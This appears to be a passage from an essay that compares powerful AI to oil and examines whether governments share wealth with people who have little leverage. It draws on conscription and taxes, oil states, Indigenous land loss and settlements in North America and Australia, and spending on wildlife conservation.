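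Scheve and Stasavage found a strong link between conscription in the world wars and progressive taxes, which take a larger share from higher incomes. They found little evidence that democracy had the same effect, according to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of their later book. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion. She found that top tax rates rose substantially in wars in which more than 2% of a country's population served, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

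Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. War also leaves governments in debt, in some cases by more than 150% of GDP, and governments may have taxed the rich simply because the rich had the money.

Because deaths vary from place to place while debt is a national burden, Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, could use local variation in deaths to test the fairness argument. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers killed in the First World War to parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. For each additional percentage point of a constituency's conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. MPs from places with more deaths were also more likely to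 vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev does not rule out that debt mattered too.

The British government no longer needed these soldiers when MPs cast those votes, so military usefulness alone cannot explain the taxes. Voters seem to have kept using the wartime claim in peacetime politics. The claim weakened as memories of the wars faded, and supporters of progressive taxes went on the defensive. High taxes on the rich also do not necessarily mean transfers to the poor, since some of the money repaid the government's lenders.

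### States that live on oil

A government that collects most of its money from oil needs neither its people's taxes nor much of their work. Political scientists call this a rentier state because it depends on rents, meaning income from owning a resource. According to rentier theory, its rulers can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces, so citizens have less reason to demand a say in government and less power to get one.

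Researchers have long disputed whether oil keeps autocrats in power. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil. Weak institutions, for example, might cause both oil dependence and autocracy. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods, with data going back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on resources did not lead to more authoritarian government. Some of their results suggested that it made government less authoritarian.

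In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and agreed with this conclusion only for the years before about 1980. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms, and the money began to reach rulers. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo had found, but Andersen and Ross point out that they should be compared with countries without oil, which changed much more.

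Andersen and Ross are more convincing here, because the rentier argument applies only when the government gets the money. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say that researchers still disagree about whether a general political resource curse exists, but that substantial evidence shows oil stabilises authoritarian rule. Oil does not necessarily ruin a democracy. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, trace recent threats to democracy in Guyana, where companies found vast oil deposits in 2015, to ethnic divisions and winner-take-all politics that long predate the discovery.

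### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Autocrats who don't need their people can still differ greatly in how they treat them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle controlled the oil money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263.

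Oman's rulers had not always been generous. Sultan Said received growing oil revenue in the late 1960s but spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He thought schools would encourage rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

Rebels who wanted to overthrow Oman's monarchy were gaining ground by 1970, and the Sultan's son, Qaboos, deposed his father with British support. Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. Security spending also grew, because there was enough oil money for both. The army defeated the rebels by 1976, but the new services survived. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes often outlast the threat that prompted them because cuts would give opponents a cause to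 rally around.

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog compared countries that faced a serious movement against the central government with a weighted mix of countries that did not. In oil-rich states, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison mix over the fifteen years after the threat began. Similar threats made almost no difference in oil-poor states, and separatist movements did not raise secondary enrolment in oil-rich ones. The effect appeared with left-wing movements but not clearly with others. The main estimate for secondary schools is based on only nine oil-rich countries under threat.

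These results suggest that wealth and leverage work together. Oman's oil money did little for its people until its rulers were afraid, while frightened rulers in poor countries could not afford the same response. Qaboos may also have cared about his people, since he had complained privately that his father was cut off from them. But the rebellion gave him a reason to act and the support he needed to take power.

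### Norway and Alaska

Norwegians had leverage before they had oil, because their country had been a stable democracy with little corruption since 1905. They still work and pay taxes, and oil provides about 30% of government revenue. The Intelligence Curse, an essay that compares powerful AI to oil, puts Norway's public oil fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall widely, but not what would happen if its people were no longer needed as workers or taxpayers.

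Alaska makes a more direct transfer. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. Recipients do not have to work or be useful to anyone. But when oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, so Alaskans could vote against politicians who reduced the payment but could not make a court enforce it.

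### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work in private companies. Citizens receive free health care and schooling, subsidies and often well-paid government jobs, while most migrants receive only their wages and a few basic services. If transfers depended on economic usefulness, migrants would receive far more.

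Migrants have little leverage despite being useful, because employers can replace each one from a large pool of poor workers abroad. They cannot vote, have little freedom to strike, and may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. Citizens do not vote their rulers out either, but they are much harder to expel, so an angry citizen remains a problem for the government for life. They also have relatives in the army and the ministries. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can provoke it.

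Membership matters for reasons besides fear. Many people in the Gulf regard the oil as the nation's property, so they see payments to citizens as a right and payments to foreigners as charity. Having few citizens also makes it cheaper to be generous to each of them. A government that shares $10 billion among one million citizens can give each $10,000, but including nine million migrants would cut that to $1,000. Citizens therefore have a strong reason to keep others out.

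The case of Kuwait's stateless Bidoon helps separate the effect of citizenship from the effects of culture and length of residence. Most are Arabs whose families have lived in Kuwait for generations, and many served in the army and police before Iraq invaded in 1990. Despite their military service and resemblance to the majority, they lack citizenship and receive far less from the state than Kuwaitis do.

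Alaska's politicians also tried to favour established members. Their first plan would have paid people more for each year they had lived in the state, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. Unlike Gulf migrants, newcomers to Alaska had a constitution and a court to protect them.

### People who neither vote nor work

Rich countries spend heavily on people with no leverage of their own, including children and people with severe disabilities or dementia, many of whom will never work again. This spending may reflect voters' own interests as well as concern for the powerless, because most of these people have relatives who vote, and many voters expect to need similar care one day.

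Children cannot vote, but they can benefit when the adults who care for them gain political power. Fathers could vote long before mothers could, and presumably most of them loved their children, yet Miller found that governments did much more to protect children's health once women had the vote. Black children in the South gained more school funding after their parents could register. *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) found a related pattern in data from 3,167 Brazilian municipalities. Deaths among children under five fell after voters elected a female mayor.

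Governments also have an economic reason to invest in children, who will later work and pay taxes. That reason does not apply to people with dementia. Voters support dementia care, as they do pensions, partly for their own sake and their parents'.

Aid to people born with severe intellectual disabilities is the hardest case to explain by self-interest. Other voters know they were not born with such a disability, though they might have a child who is. The affected families are too few to win elections by themselves, so much of their support must come from people who expect nothing in return. Concern for others therefore explains part of the aid they receive.

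Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how far voters' concern for poor people goes without family ties or self-interest. Poor people abroad usually have no relatives voting in donor countries, and few voters in those countries expect to end up in their situation. Rich countries spend only a small fraction as much on them as on social programmes at home, even after accounting for what people at home pay into those programmes.

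Disabled and mentally ill people can lose protection when their relatives lose political power. In 1940 and 1941 the Nazi government gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and homes for disabled people. Many had families who loved them, but those families could no longer vote the government out or rely on the courts. Protests by relatives and clergy probably helped persuade Hitler to halt the gassings in August 1941, but hospital staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war.

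## Indigenous peoples and the land they held

Indigenous peoples once held all of North America and Australia, and settlers generally wanted their land more than their labour. Governments took most of that land and later paid for clinics, schools and legal settlements. Counting only the payments would make these governments look steadily more generous, so the best measure here is the net transfer, which is the payments minus the value of the land taken.

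### The raid-or-trade model

Settlers in the early United States could buy Indigenous land or fight for it. Anderson and McChesney (1994) model this choice in *Raid or Trade?*, assuming that each side does whichever leaves it better off after costs. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* applies the same assumption to tribes' dealings with one another. War is expensive for both sides, so there is usually a price at which both would rather trade. That price depends on how each side expects to do in a fight.

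Suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to the tribe that lives there. In a war, the tribe would lose 20 in lives and property. A treaty would cost the settlers 20 in councils, interpreters and surveys, on top of the price of the land. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| | Even strength | Settlers stronger | Settlers stronger, taxpayers fund the army |
|---|---|---|---|
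| Settlers' chance of winning | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of war to the settlers | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Value of war to the settlers | 20 | 60 | 85 |
| Most they would pay the tribe | 60 | 20 | nothing |
| Least the tribe would accept | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | treaty | treaty on worse terms | war |

When the sides are evenly matched, the settlers have a 50% chance of winning land worth 100 and would spend 30 on the war, so fighting is worth 20 to them. A treaty at any price up to 60 leaves them at least as well off. The tribe expects to get 30 from fighting but lose 20, so it would accept any price above 10.

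Once the settlers are likely to win a war, the tribe is better off selling its land at almost any price. In the last column, a national army does the fighting and taxpayers elsewhere pay most of the cost. War is now worth 85 to the settlers, while getting the land by treaty is worth only 80 after the cost of the treaty, even if the tribe asks nothing for it. The settlers therefore fight unless the tribe leaves without a treaty. The war destroys 50 in total, but the settlers bear only 5 of that.

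So if the model is right, the terms offered to tribes should worsen well before fighting replaces treaties.

### Treaties, battles and the standing army

In its early decades, the United States could not easily afford to fight Indigenous peoples. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war to satisfy a few intruders on Indian land would cost other Americans, in taxes, a thousand times what the settlements were worth. *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of Anderson and McChesney's article, reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830.

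Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney, who says that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next thirty years battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles soared while treaties stopped. Tierney, following Anderson and McChesney, connects the change to the standing army that the government created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias.

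The army also had its own reasons to fight, since officers' careers and budgets depended on it. The American Conservative adds that peoples of the Great Plains followed the bison herds and could not easily enforce a claim to particular land, which made trade harder. In the example, that would raise the cost of a treaty above 20.

The timing fits the model, but the count of treaties after the Civil War is weak evidence. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, though it agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. So battles would have outnumbered new treaties after that date whatever the settlers preferred. Railways and gold rushes also made western land more valuable in the same decades that the army grew.

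Using militias did not guarantee peace either. California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. Volunteer companies did much of the killing, and disease and hunger also contributed to the decline. The state and federal governments reimbursed many of these volunteers, which fits the model's most important claim, that people fight more readily when others pay.

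### How the terms of treaties changed

The political scientist Arthur Spirling collected around 600 treaties and agreements between the United States and American Indian tribes from 1784 to 1911, and used software to calculate how similar their wording was (Spirling 2014, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*). He placed each one on a scale from mild to harsh according to what it required of the tribe, using well-known examples from historical texts as a guide.

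Historians had pointed to 1871 as a possible turning point, because the president then lost the power to negotiate treaties and the House of Representatives gained a say. Spirling found little change at that date. Treaty terms had become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. Battles began to outnumber treaties about two decades later, and the model predicts that order. Spirling concludes that specific institutions make little difference to the weaker side when it faces overwhelming power.

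His scale measures wording, and a mildly worded treaty helps little if the other side breaks it. But evidence on prices supports the same conclusion. Wood (1992) concluded in *The elasticity of force* that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Indian land. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes a buyer's market after 1812, in which poverty and pressure from settlers left Indians little choice but to sell, and officials often got consent by fraud or duress.

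The courts alone could not protect tribes. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The Cherokee had productive farms there, and prospectors had recently found gold. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a removal treaty that the nation's own government rejected. The army enforced the treaty anyway and marched the Cherokee west on a journey that killed several thousand people.

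Federal officials also pressed Native people in Michigan to move, but only 651 of about 8,000 did. Demand for land was lower in Michigan than in Georgia, so settlers gave up less by letting Native people stay. The Michigan communities had no better army than the Cherokee, which suggests that what settlers stood to lose explains much of the difference in how the two groups were treated.

In California, too, Native nations came under pressure because their land was valuable. In 1851 more than 100 nations there agreed in treaties to give up about 66 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Senator John Weller explained that some of the promised reservations contained minerals. Once miners wanted that land, he said, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders."

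### How much land the tribes lost

Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, compared the earliest documented lands of tribes in the contiguous United States with the lands that governments recognise as theirs today. The total area fell from 7.0 million square kilometres to 0.43 million, a loss of 93.9%. Several tribes often used the same land, and counting that land once for each tribe raises the loss to 98.9%.

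Of the tribes in the data, 42.1% have no recognised land. The others hold an average of 2.6% of their former area, and half of them hold 0.4% or less. The average distance between a tribe's old and new lands is 239 kilometres, but some peoples went much further. The government sent some of the Modoc more than 2,500 kilometres, from the border of California and Oregon to Oklahoma.

These figures are approximate. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as a tribe's historical land if the tribe held any territory there, which exaggerates each tribe's area, though the records also miss some tribes. The modern total includes large statistical areas in Oklahoma where non-Native people own most of the land. No plausible correction would change the conclusion that the loss was nearly complete.

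The replacement land is worse in several ways. It has almost two more days a year above 100°F (about 38°C), gets 23% less rain, and is 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas basins. For farming, the differences are mixed, since the land is lower and less rugged, which usually helps farmers, but also hotter and drier. Average drought conditions are slightly milder, and average wildfire risk is about the same.

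Settlers took most of the land and left tribes with what seemed least useful at the time. They could not have known in the nineteenth century where all the oil was, so they cannot have left tribes with less of it entirely on purpose. Land that settlers thought was poor sometimes proved valuable. The Osage bought a reservation in Oklahoma that turned out to hold a great deal of oil, and in the 1920s white neighbours murdered dozens of Osage, often to inherit their oil income.

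The United States kept taking Native land after the wars had ended. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, federal officials divided many reservations into individual plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers. Many Native owners later lost their plots through sales, debts and taxes. Farrell and colleagues cite the usual estimate that tribes lost 90 million acres in this way, about two thirds of what they still had in 1887. American income per person roughly doubled between 1887 and 1929, so the country was taking land from people who could no longer resist as it became one of the richest in the world.

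### Claims and settlements in the United States

Congress stopped dividing reservations in 1934, and in 1946 it created the Indian Claims Commission to hear tribes' complaints about past dealings. The commission could award money but not land, and it had awarded about $818 million by the time it closed in 1978. It usually valued land at its price when the government took it, generally added no interest, and could deduct some of what the government had spent on the tribe since.

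Many supporters of the commission wanted to settle old claims so that the government could end its special obligations to tribes. Congress ended them for more than 100 tribes and bands in the 1950s and 1960s, under a policy called termination. Peter Carr Jones, who used software to analyse the commission's decisions, considers the commission a modest, symbolic step towards keeping federal promises. He notes that many scholars of indigenous history see it as harmful to tribal sovereignty.

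The rule on interest made a large difference in the case of the Black Hills of South Dakota. The Lakota Sioux surrendered the hills in 1877 after what the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains calls manipulation. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million for the land plus about $88 million in interest, so more than four fifths of the award was interest. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. The money remains in government accounts and has grown to well over $1 billion.

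Alaska's Native peoples did much better because they settled when others needed their claims resolved. Oil companies found the huge Prudhoe Bay field in 1968 and wanted to build a pipeline across the state. But Native groups claimed most of the land, and the federal government had frozen land transfers until Congress resolved those claims. In 1971 Congress gave them 44 million acres, about 12% of the state, and $962.5 million in exchange for their claims to the rest of Alaska. The cash was more than the Indian Claims Commission awarded to all other tribes in 32 years.

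Like the American workers whose representatives' votes were needed for trade deals, Alaska Natives had something to withhold, though only for a short time. The settlement was also cheap for the other side, because more than half of the cash came from a share of mineral revenue and the state kept Prudhoe Bay.

Old treaties became more useful once officials would obey the courts. Judges interpret a treaty with a tribe as the tribe would have understood it and resolve doubts in the tribe's favour, a rule that *Indian Canon Originalism* traces to a Supreme Court decision of 1832. In treaties of the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State kept the right to fish "in common with" settlers. In 1974, with the treaties and the tribes' military strength unchanged, a federal judge ruled that this right entitled them to up to half of the salmon catch. They had been getting a few percent. White fishermen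 protested and state officials resisted, but the Supreme Court upheld the main ruling in 1979 and federal officials helped to enforce it.

### American spending on Native health

Tribes gave up most of their land in exchange for money and promises of support, so federal spending on them is partly payment of a debt. In *A Quiet Crisis* (2003), the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, an independent federal agency, concluded that this funding did not meet basic and urgent needs in health, education, policing and housing. The Commission added later that year that, since the early 1980s, the federal government had spent far more per person on programmes for the general population than on Native programmes.

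Fifteen years later, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Broken Promises* (2018) reported some progress but found that the crisis remained. It also found that the government had not kept accurate and consistent records of its spending on Native Americans, which makes any long-run comparison uncertain. Fonseca (2018), in *US fails in funding obligation to Native Americans*, reported that funding had been mostly flat since 2003.

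The best figures are for health care. The Indian Health Service (IHS) runs or pays for hospitals and clinics for members of recognised tribes. The 2003 figures below come from the New York Times Institute's *Program Costs per Person*, and the 2017 figures from *Indian Health Service* (2018), a comparison by GAO, Congress's audit office.

| Programme | Spending per person, 2003 | Spending per person, 2017 | IHS as a share of it, 2003 | IHS as a share of it, 2017 |
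|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Health Service | $1,914 | $4,078 | – | – |
| Medicaid (people on low incomes) | $3,879 | $8,109 | 49% | 50% |
| Veterans' health care | $5,214 | $10,692 | 37% | 38% |
| Medicare (mostly people over 65) | $5,915 | $13,185 | 32% | 31% |

Over fourteen years, IHS spending per person more than doubled before adjusting for inflation, but so did spending in the other programmes, so its relative position hardly changed. GAO warns against using such figures to decide whether funding is sufficient. Medicare's patients are much older, and about three quarters of IHS patients reported having other health coverage. Counting only people who used the service in a given year would raise the IHS figure to $5,173. These differences explain part of the gap, but they would not explain why the gap stayed so constant as the country grew richer.

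Anyone who meets the rules for Medicare or Medicaid is entitled to have covered care paid for, however many people qualify. The IHS gets a fixed sum from Congress each year, and when the money runs short it has to ration care from outside providers. *Empirical Evidence and Conceptual Framework to Address the Indian Health Service Underfunding* reports that between 2001 and 2004 legislators proposed making IHS funding an entitlement, but Congress did not approve the change.

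Federal prisoners are a revealing comparison because few can vote. In 2003 the government spent $3,803 on health care per prisoner, about twice what the IHS spent per patient. Some of the difference is because prisoners cannot get care anywhere else. But prisoners also have a right they can sue over, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that officials may not deliberately ignore their serious medical needs. The Mercatus Center's *Increasing Funding for the Indian Health Service* attributes a later figure of $8,600 per prisoner to GAO, but GAO's 2018 comparison did not include prisons.

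The IHS budget has grown roughly as fast as the economy. It rose from about $517 million in 1980 to about $1 billion in 1990, according to GAO's *Indian Health Service* (1991), while American GDP slightly more than doubled. Between 2013 and 2024 it grew 69%, according to testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee, while GDP grew a little over 70%. Neither comparison adjusts for inflation, and both imply an income elasticity of about 1.

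Congress gave the Indian Health Service $8.05 billion for 2026, slightly less than the year before, according to Native News Online. A working group of tribal representatives had recommended $63.04 billion, its estimate of full funding. Because the tribes stood to benefit from a higher figure, the true shortfall may be smaller, but the gap is too large for bargaining alone to explain.

The government asked for $9.1 billion for 2027, according to HHS's *IHS Testimony on the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026). About $2 billion of this would cover tribes' costs in running their own health programmes. The estimate reflects a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that the government must reimburse more of those costs. Six hospitals and clinics on a 1993 list of building projects still need a total of $6.3 billion. Native Americans' life expectancy was 70.1 years in 2023, 8.3 years below the national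 figure and about the same as the national figure in 1962.

### Canada

Canadian spending has grown much faster. Federal spending on Indigenous priorities rose from about C$11 billion in 2015–16 to over C$32 billion in 2024–25, or from roughly 0.55% of GDP to just over 1%. Real income per person hardly grew in that decade, so greater wealth cannot explain the increase. A new government had promised reconciliation in 2015, after a national commission documented the abuse of Indigenous children in residential schools. Courts and tribunals were also making inaction expensive. The government's estimate of what it might owe on Indigenous claims rose from C$11 billion in 2015 to C$76 billion in 2023.

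The largest settlement concerned child welfare. In 2016 the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal found that the federal government had discriminated against First Nations children by underfunding services on reserves. The government contested the tribunal's compensation order for years before agreeing to a C$23.3 billion settlement, which a court approved in 2023.

The Robinson treaties of 1850 provide an unusually direct test of whether wealth alone makes a government share more. Anishinaabe peoples gave up a large territory north of Lakes Huron and Superior, and the Crown promised them a yearly payment that would grow if the territory produced enough revenue for the Crown to pay more without loss. The Crown raised the payment to $4 per person in 1875 and has not raised it since, although companies have taken enormous wealth from the territory's mines and forests.

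The Crown had become far richer, had promised to share, and could do so at little cost, yet it waited until the recipients sued. After they won in the lower courts, Canada and Ontario agreed in 2023 to pay the Lake Huron group C$10 billion for past losses. In 2024, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the Crown had dishonourably breached both treaties.

More money has not always brought better services. Canada's Auditor General reported in October 2025 that spending by the department that serves First Nations had risen by 84% since 2019–20, but that its progress on more than half of the recommendations from earlier audits was unsatisfactory. The federal budget of November 2025 ended the rapid growth in spending. The government asked most departments to save up to 15% over three years and the two Indigenous departments to save about 2%, a preference that foreign aid did not receive.

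### Australia

British settlers signed no recognised treaties with Aboriginal peoples, and Australian law long treated the continent as though nobody had owned it. The High Court rejected that doctrine in the *Mabo* case of 1992 and recognised native title, meaning rights to land under Indigenous peoples' own laws. But native title survived only where governments had not extinguished it, for example by selling the land as freehold. The ruling therefore did not affect homes or most farms, and the land that Aboriginal peoples have recovered since is mostly remote.

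Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that governments spent A$33.4 billion on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in 2015–16. That came to A$44,886 per person, twice the figure for other Australians. Unlike the American health figures, the estimate covers nearly all federal, state and local government spending. More than four fifths of the money paid for services open to all Australians, such as schools and hospitals.

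Spending twice as much on Indigenous Australians does not mean being twice as generous to them. They use some services more because they are poorer and in worse health, and a clinic costs more to run in the desert than in Sydney. The total also includes police and prisons, and a government gives a group nothing by spending more on jailing its members. Some of the other spending repairs damage that earlier governments caused.

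Outcomes have improved slowly. The gap in life expectancy between Indigenous and other Australians was 8.8 years for men and 8.1 for women in 2020–22. By mid-2025 only four of the 19 national targets for closing such gaps were on track, while imprisonment, suicide and the number of children in state care were getting worse. The 2025–26 federal budget included about A$840 million over six years for services in the remote Northern Territory. In 2023 voters rejected, by about 60% to 40%, a proposal for an Indigenous body to advise Parliament. It would have cost most voters almost nothing, so money was probably not the main obstacle.

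### Wealth, leverage or the end of the land rush

Wealth made today's payments affordable. A poor country could not easily spend 1% of its GDP on one small group, and nineteenth-century governments did not have modern hospitals to offer. But wealth did not make governments start providing this support or stop taking land. The United States took land faster as it grew richer, partly because wealth and population gave it a stronger army and more uses for the land. Canada's spending on Indigenous peoples tripled while income per person was almost flat.

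Restored leverage fits the timing of particular gains better than growing wealth does. Alaska's settlement, the Washington tribes' share of the salmon, Canada's large payments and the recent rise in American reimbursements all followed a legal claim or a court ruling. Votes seem to have mattered less. Congress made all Native Americans citizens in 1924, but some states kept them from voting for decades, and the termination policy came after citizenship. Native Americans are also too small a minority to decide many elections.

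This leverage is unusual, though, because the majority it binds could take it away. The Cherokee won in court in 1832 but still lost their land within a few years, whereas the tribes that won their fishing case in 1974 received the fish they were owed. Between those dates, the majority had become more willing to let courts enforce such rulings against its own members. Some of that change was probably moral, and Native activism helped bring it about. Black southerners' gains after 1965 also depended on outsiders who were willing to enforce their rights.

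The less flattering explanation is that governments became generous once they had what they wanted. This fits what they gave well. The Indian Claims Commission paid in money rather than land, *Mabo* exempted freehold, and most of the land that governments have returned was land few other people were using. The explanation fits the timing less well, because Congress kept breaking up reservations for more than forty years after the Indian Wars ended, and spending stayed low for decades after that. Taking nearly all the land may have been a condition for generosity, but it was not enough to produce it.

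A court award of land that other people still value is a better test. In August 2025 a judge in British Columbia ruled that the Cowichan people held title to several hundred acres in Richmond, a suburb of Vancouver, including some land that private owners had bought. The ruling alarmed homeowners and lenders, and the federal, provincial and city governments moved to appeal. The same governments had been negotiating over remote land for years with much less public anger.

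### What was returned and what was taken

By the twentieth century, the United States had paid about $800 million for Indian lands, according to the Independent Institute. Farrell and colleagues measured a loss of about 1.6 billion acres, so the average price was roughly 50 cents an acre. From 1820, the government's minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre. At that price, the land would have cost about $2 billion, or $1.2 billion more than the government paid. The Indian Claims Commission's $818 million appears to cover two thirds of that difference.

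That comparison leaves out more than a century of inflation and interest. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole shortfall dates from 1875. American prices have risen nearly thirtyfold since then. With interest at 1% a year above inflation, the debt would now be about $160 billion, and at 3% it would be about $3 trillion. The yearly interest would be $1.6 billion or $90 billion, respectively, compared with the $9.1 billion the government wants to spend on Native health in 2027.

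So the government now gives Native Americans far less each year than the return on what it underpaid, unless that return is calculated at a low interest rate. Even the low-rate comparison probably overstates the government's generosity, because much of the spending pays for services that treaties promised separately or that other citizens also receive, and because $1.25 was a bulk price for land that often sold for more soon afterwards. The calculation also counts only the land and omits all other losses, including the people who died when they were driven from it.

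## Spending on wildlife and the treatment of animals

Animals cannot go to court for themselves, as Indigenous peoples did to recover some of what they had lost. Spending on animals is therefore a test of whether people give to those who cannot pressure them, although people also protect nature for their own benefit. For example, a wetland that shelters ducks may also keep a town from flooding.

### World spending on conservation

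*Financing Nature*, a report from the Paulson Institute (2020), estimated that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion on conserving biodiversity in 2019, or about 0.15% of world output. According to the Paulson Institute, this was nearly triple the amount spent in 2012. World output grew by roughly a fifth over the same period. Some of the increase in spending probably comes from counting more kinds of spending, but even a doubling would have been much faster than economic growth. Unlike foreign aid, conservation therefore seems to have received a rising share of income in those years.

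The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) uses a broader measure in *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), counting spending on work that protects, restores or sustainably uses ecosystems and also helps people. This spending was $220 billion in 2023, or about 0.2% of world output. It had grown by 5% in a year, somewhat faster than the world economy. The total includes wastewater treatment and support for sustainable farming, so comparing it with the 2019 figure would not show a trend, and much of it does little for wild animals.

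Governments paid about 90% of the $220 billion, nearly all of it at home. Only $6.8 billion was official finance for developing countries, where much of the world's wildlife lives. That was 55% more than in 2015, but UNEP expects recent pressure on aid budgets to limit this funding.

Both reports find that the world spends far less on protecting nature than is needed. UNEP puts the need at $571 billion a year by 2030, or 0.5% of world output. *Financing Nature* put it at $722 billion to $967 billion a year. The world could afford the full amount on either estimate.

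Much more money goes to activities that damage nature than to protecting and restoring it. UNEP puts the harmful total at $7.3 trillion in 2023, over 30 times the protective total. However, $4.9 trillion of the harmful total is private finance for industries such as utilities, energy and basic materials, and the size of a loan to a power company does not measure the damage the company does. Government spending gives a fairer comparison. Governments spent $2.4 trillion on subsidies that UNEP considers harmful, nearly half of it for fossil fuels, and $197 billion on protecting and restoring nature, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

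Governments have also set aside much more land. Protected areas covered about 8% of the world's land in 1990 and 17.6% in 2024. Their share of the ocean grew from less than 1% in 2000 to over 8%. But governments have tended to choose places they could protect without giving up much, such as ice and rock that few farmers or builders want. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that protected land in most countries was higher, steeper and further from roads and cities than other land.

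### What people would pay to save species

Researchers also use surveys to study how generosity towards nature changes with income. In contingent valuation, they describe a plan, such as saving a forest or a rare owl, and ask people the most they would pay for it. Jacobsen and Hanley (2008), in *Are there income effects on global willingness to pay for biodiversity conservation?*, combined 145 estimates from 46 such studies on six continents. They chose studies in which people were mainly valuing the existence of a species or habitat rather than their own use of it.

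Richer people offered more money but a smaller share of their income. Jacobsen and Hanley found an income elasticity of 0.38, whether they used the incomes of the people surveyed or their country's GDP per person. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) later analysed 735 estimates from 396 studies and found an elasticity of about 0.6, with a likely range of 0.5 to 0.7. Those studies covered everything that ecosystems do for people, and the elasticity was about 0.4 for water purification and 0.9 for spiritual and religious values. The table shows what the two main estimates imply.

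| | Elasticity of 0.38 | Elasticity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer when income doubles | 1.3 times as large | 1.5 times as large |
| Share of income offered | down by 35% | down by 24% |
| Offer when income grows tenfold | 2.4 times as large | 4 times as large |
| Share of income offered | down by 76% | down by 60% |

The first estimate is shaky. When Jacobsen and Hanley controlled for every difference between the studies, such as the habitat and the way the question was asked, the effect of income was no longer statistically significant. People also offered about as much for one part of a country's conservation as for all of it, which Jacobsen and Hanley suggest may be due to "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving itself. The people surveyed also didn't have to pay what they offered.

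An elasticity below 1 also does not prove that richer societies will spend a smaller share of their income on nature. The surveys ask about a fixed plan, so they measure how the price people would pay changes, not how much nature they would buy. In the earlier model of one giver, the most that someone would pay for one more unit of benefit is:

α · c^η / g^θ

This price rises by η percent when the giver's consumption c rises by 1% and g stays fixed. The surveys therefore estimate η, while the share that people would choose to spend depends on η/θ. If η is 0.38, the share rises with wealth when θ is below 0.38, which means that each further stretch of protected forest is worth nearly as much as the last. People who feel that one good national park is enough have a much higher θ.

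A low η is bad for animals whose land becomes more valuable as the economy grows. Suppose each household in a region would pay $20 a year to keep a forest and could earn $15 a year by clearing it. The households keep the forest. If their income then grows tenfold, an elasticity of 0.38 raises the amount each would pay to $48. If the earnings from clearing have also grown tenfold, to $150, the households clear the forest.

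Scarcity works in the other direction. As people accumulate goods and lose nature, each remaining piece of nature becomes worth more to them. Drupp and colleagues calculate the yearly rise in its value relative to ordinary goods as:

elasticity × (growth rate of goods − growth rate of ecosystem services)

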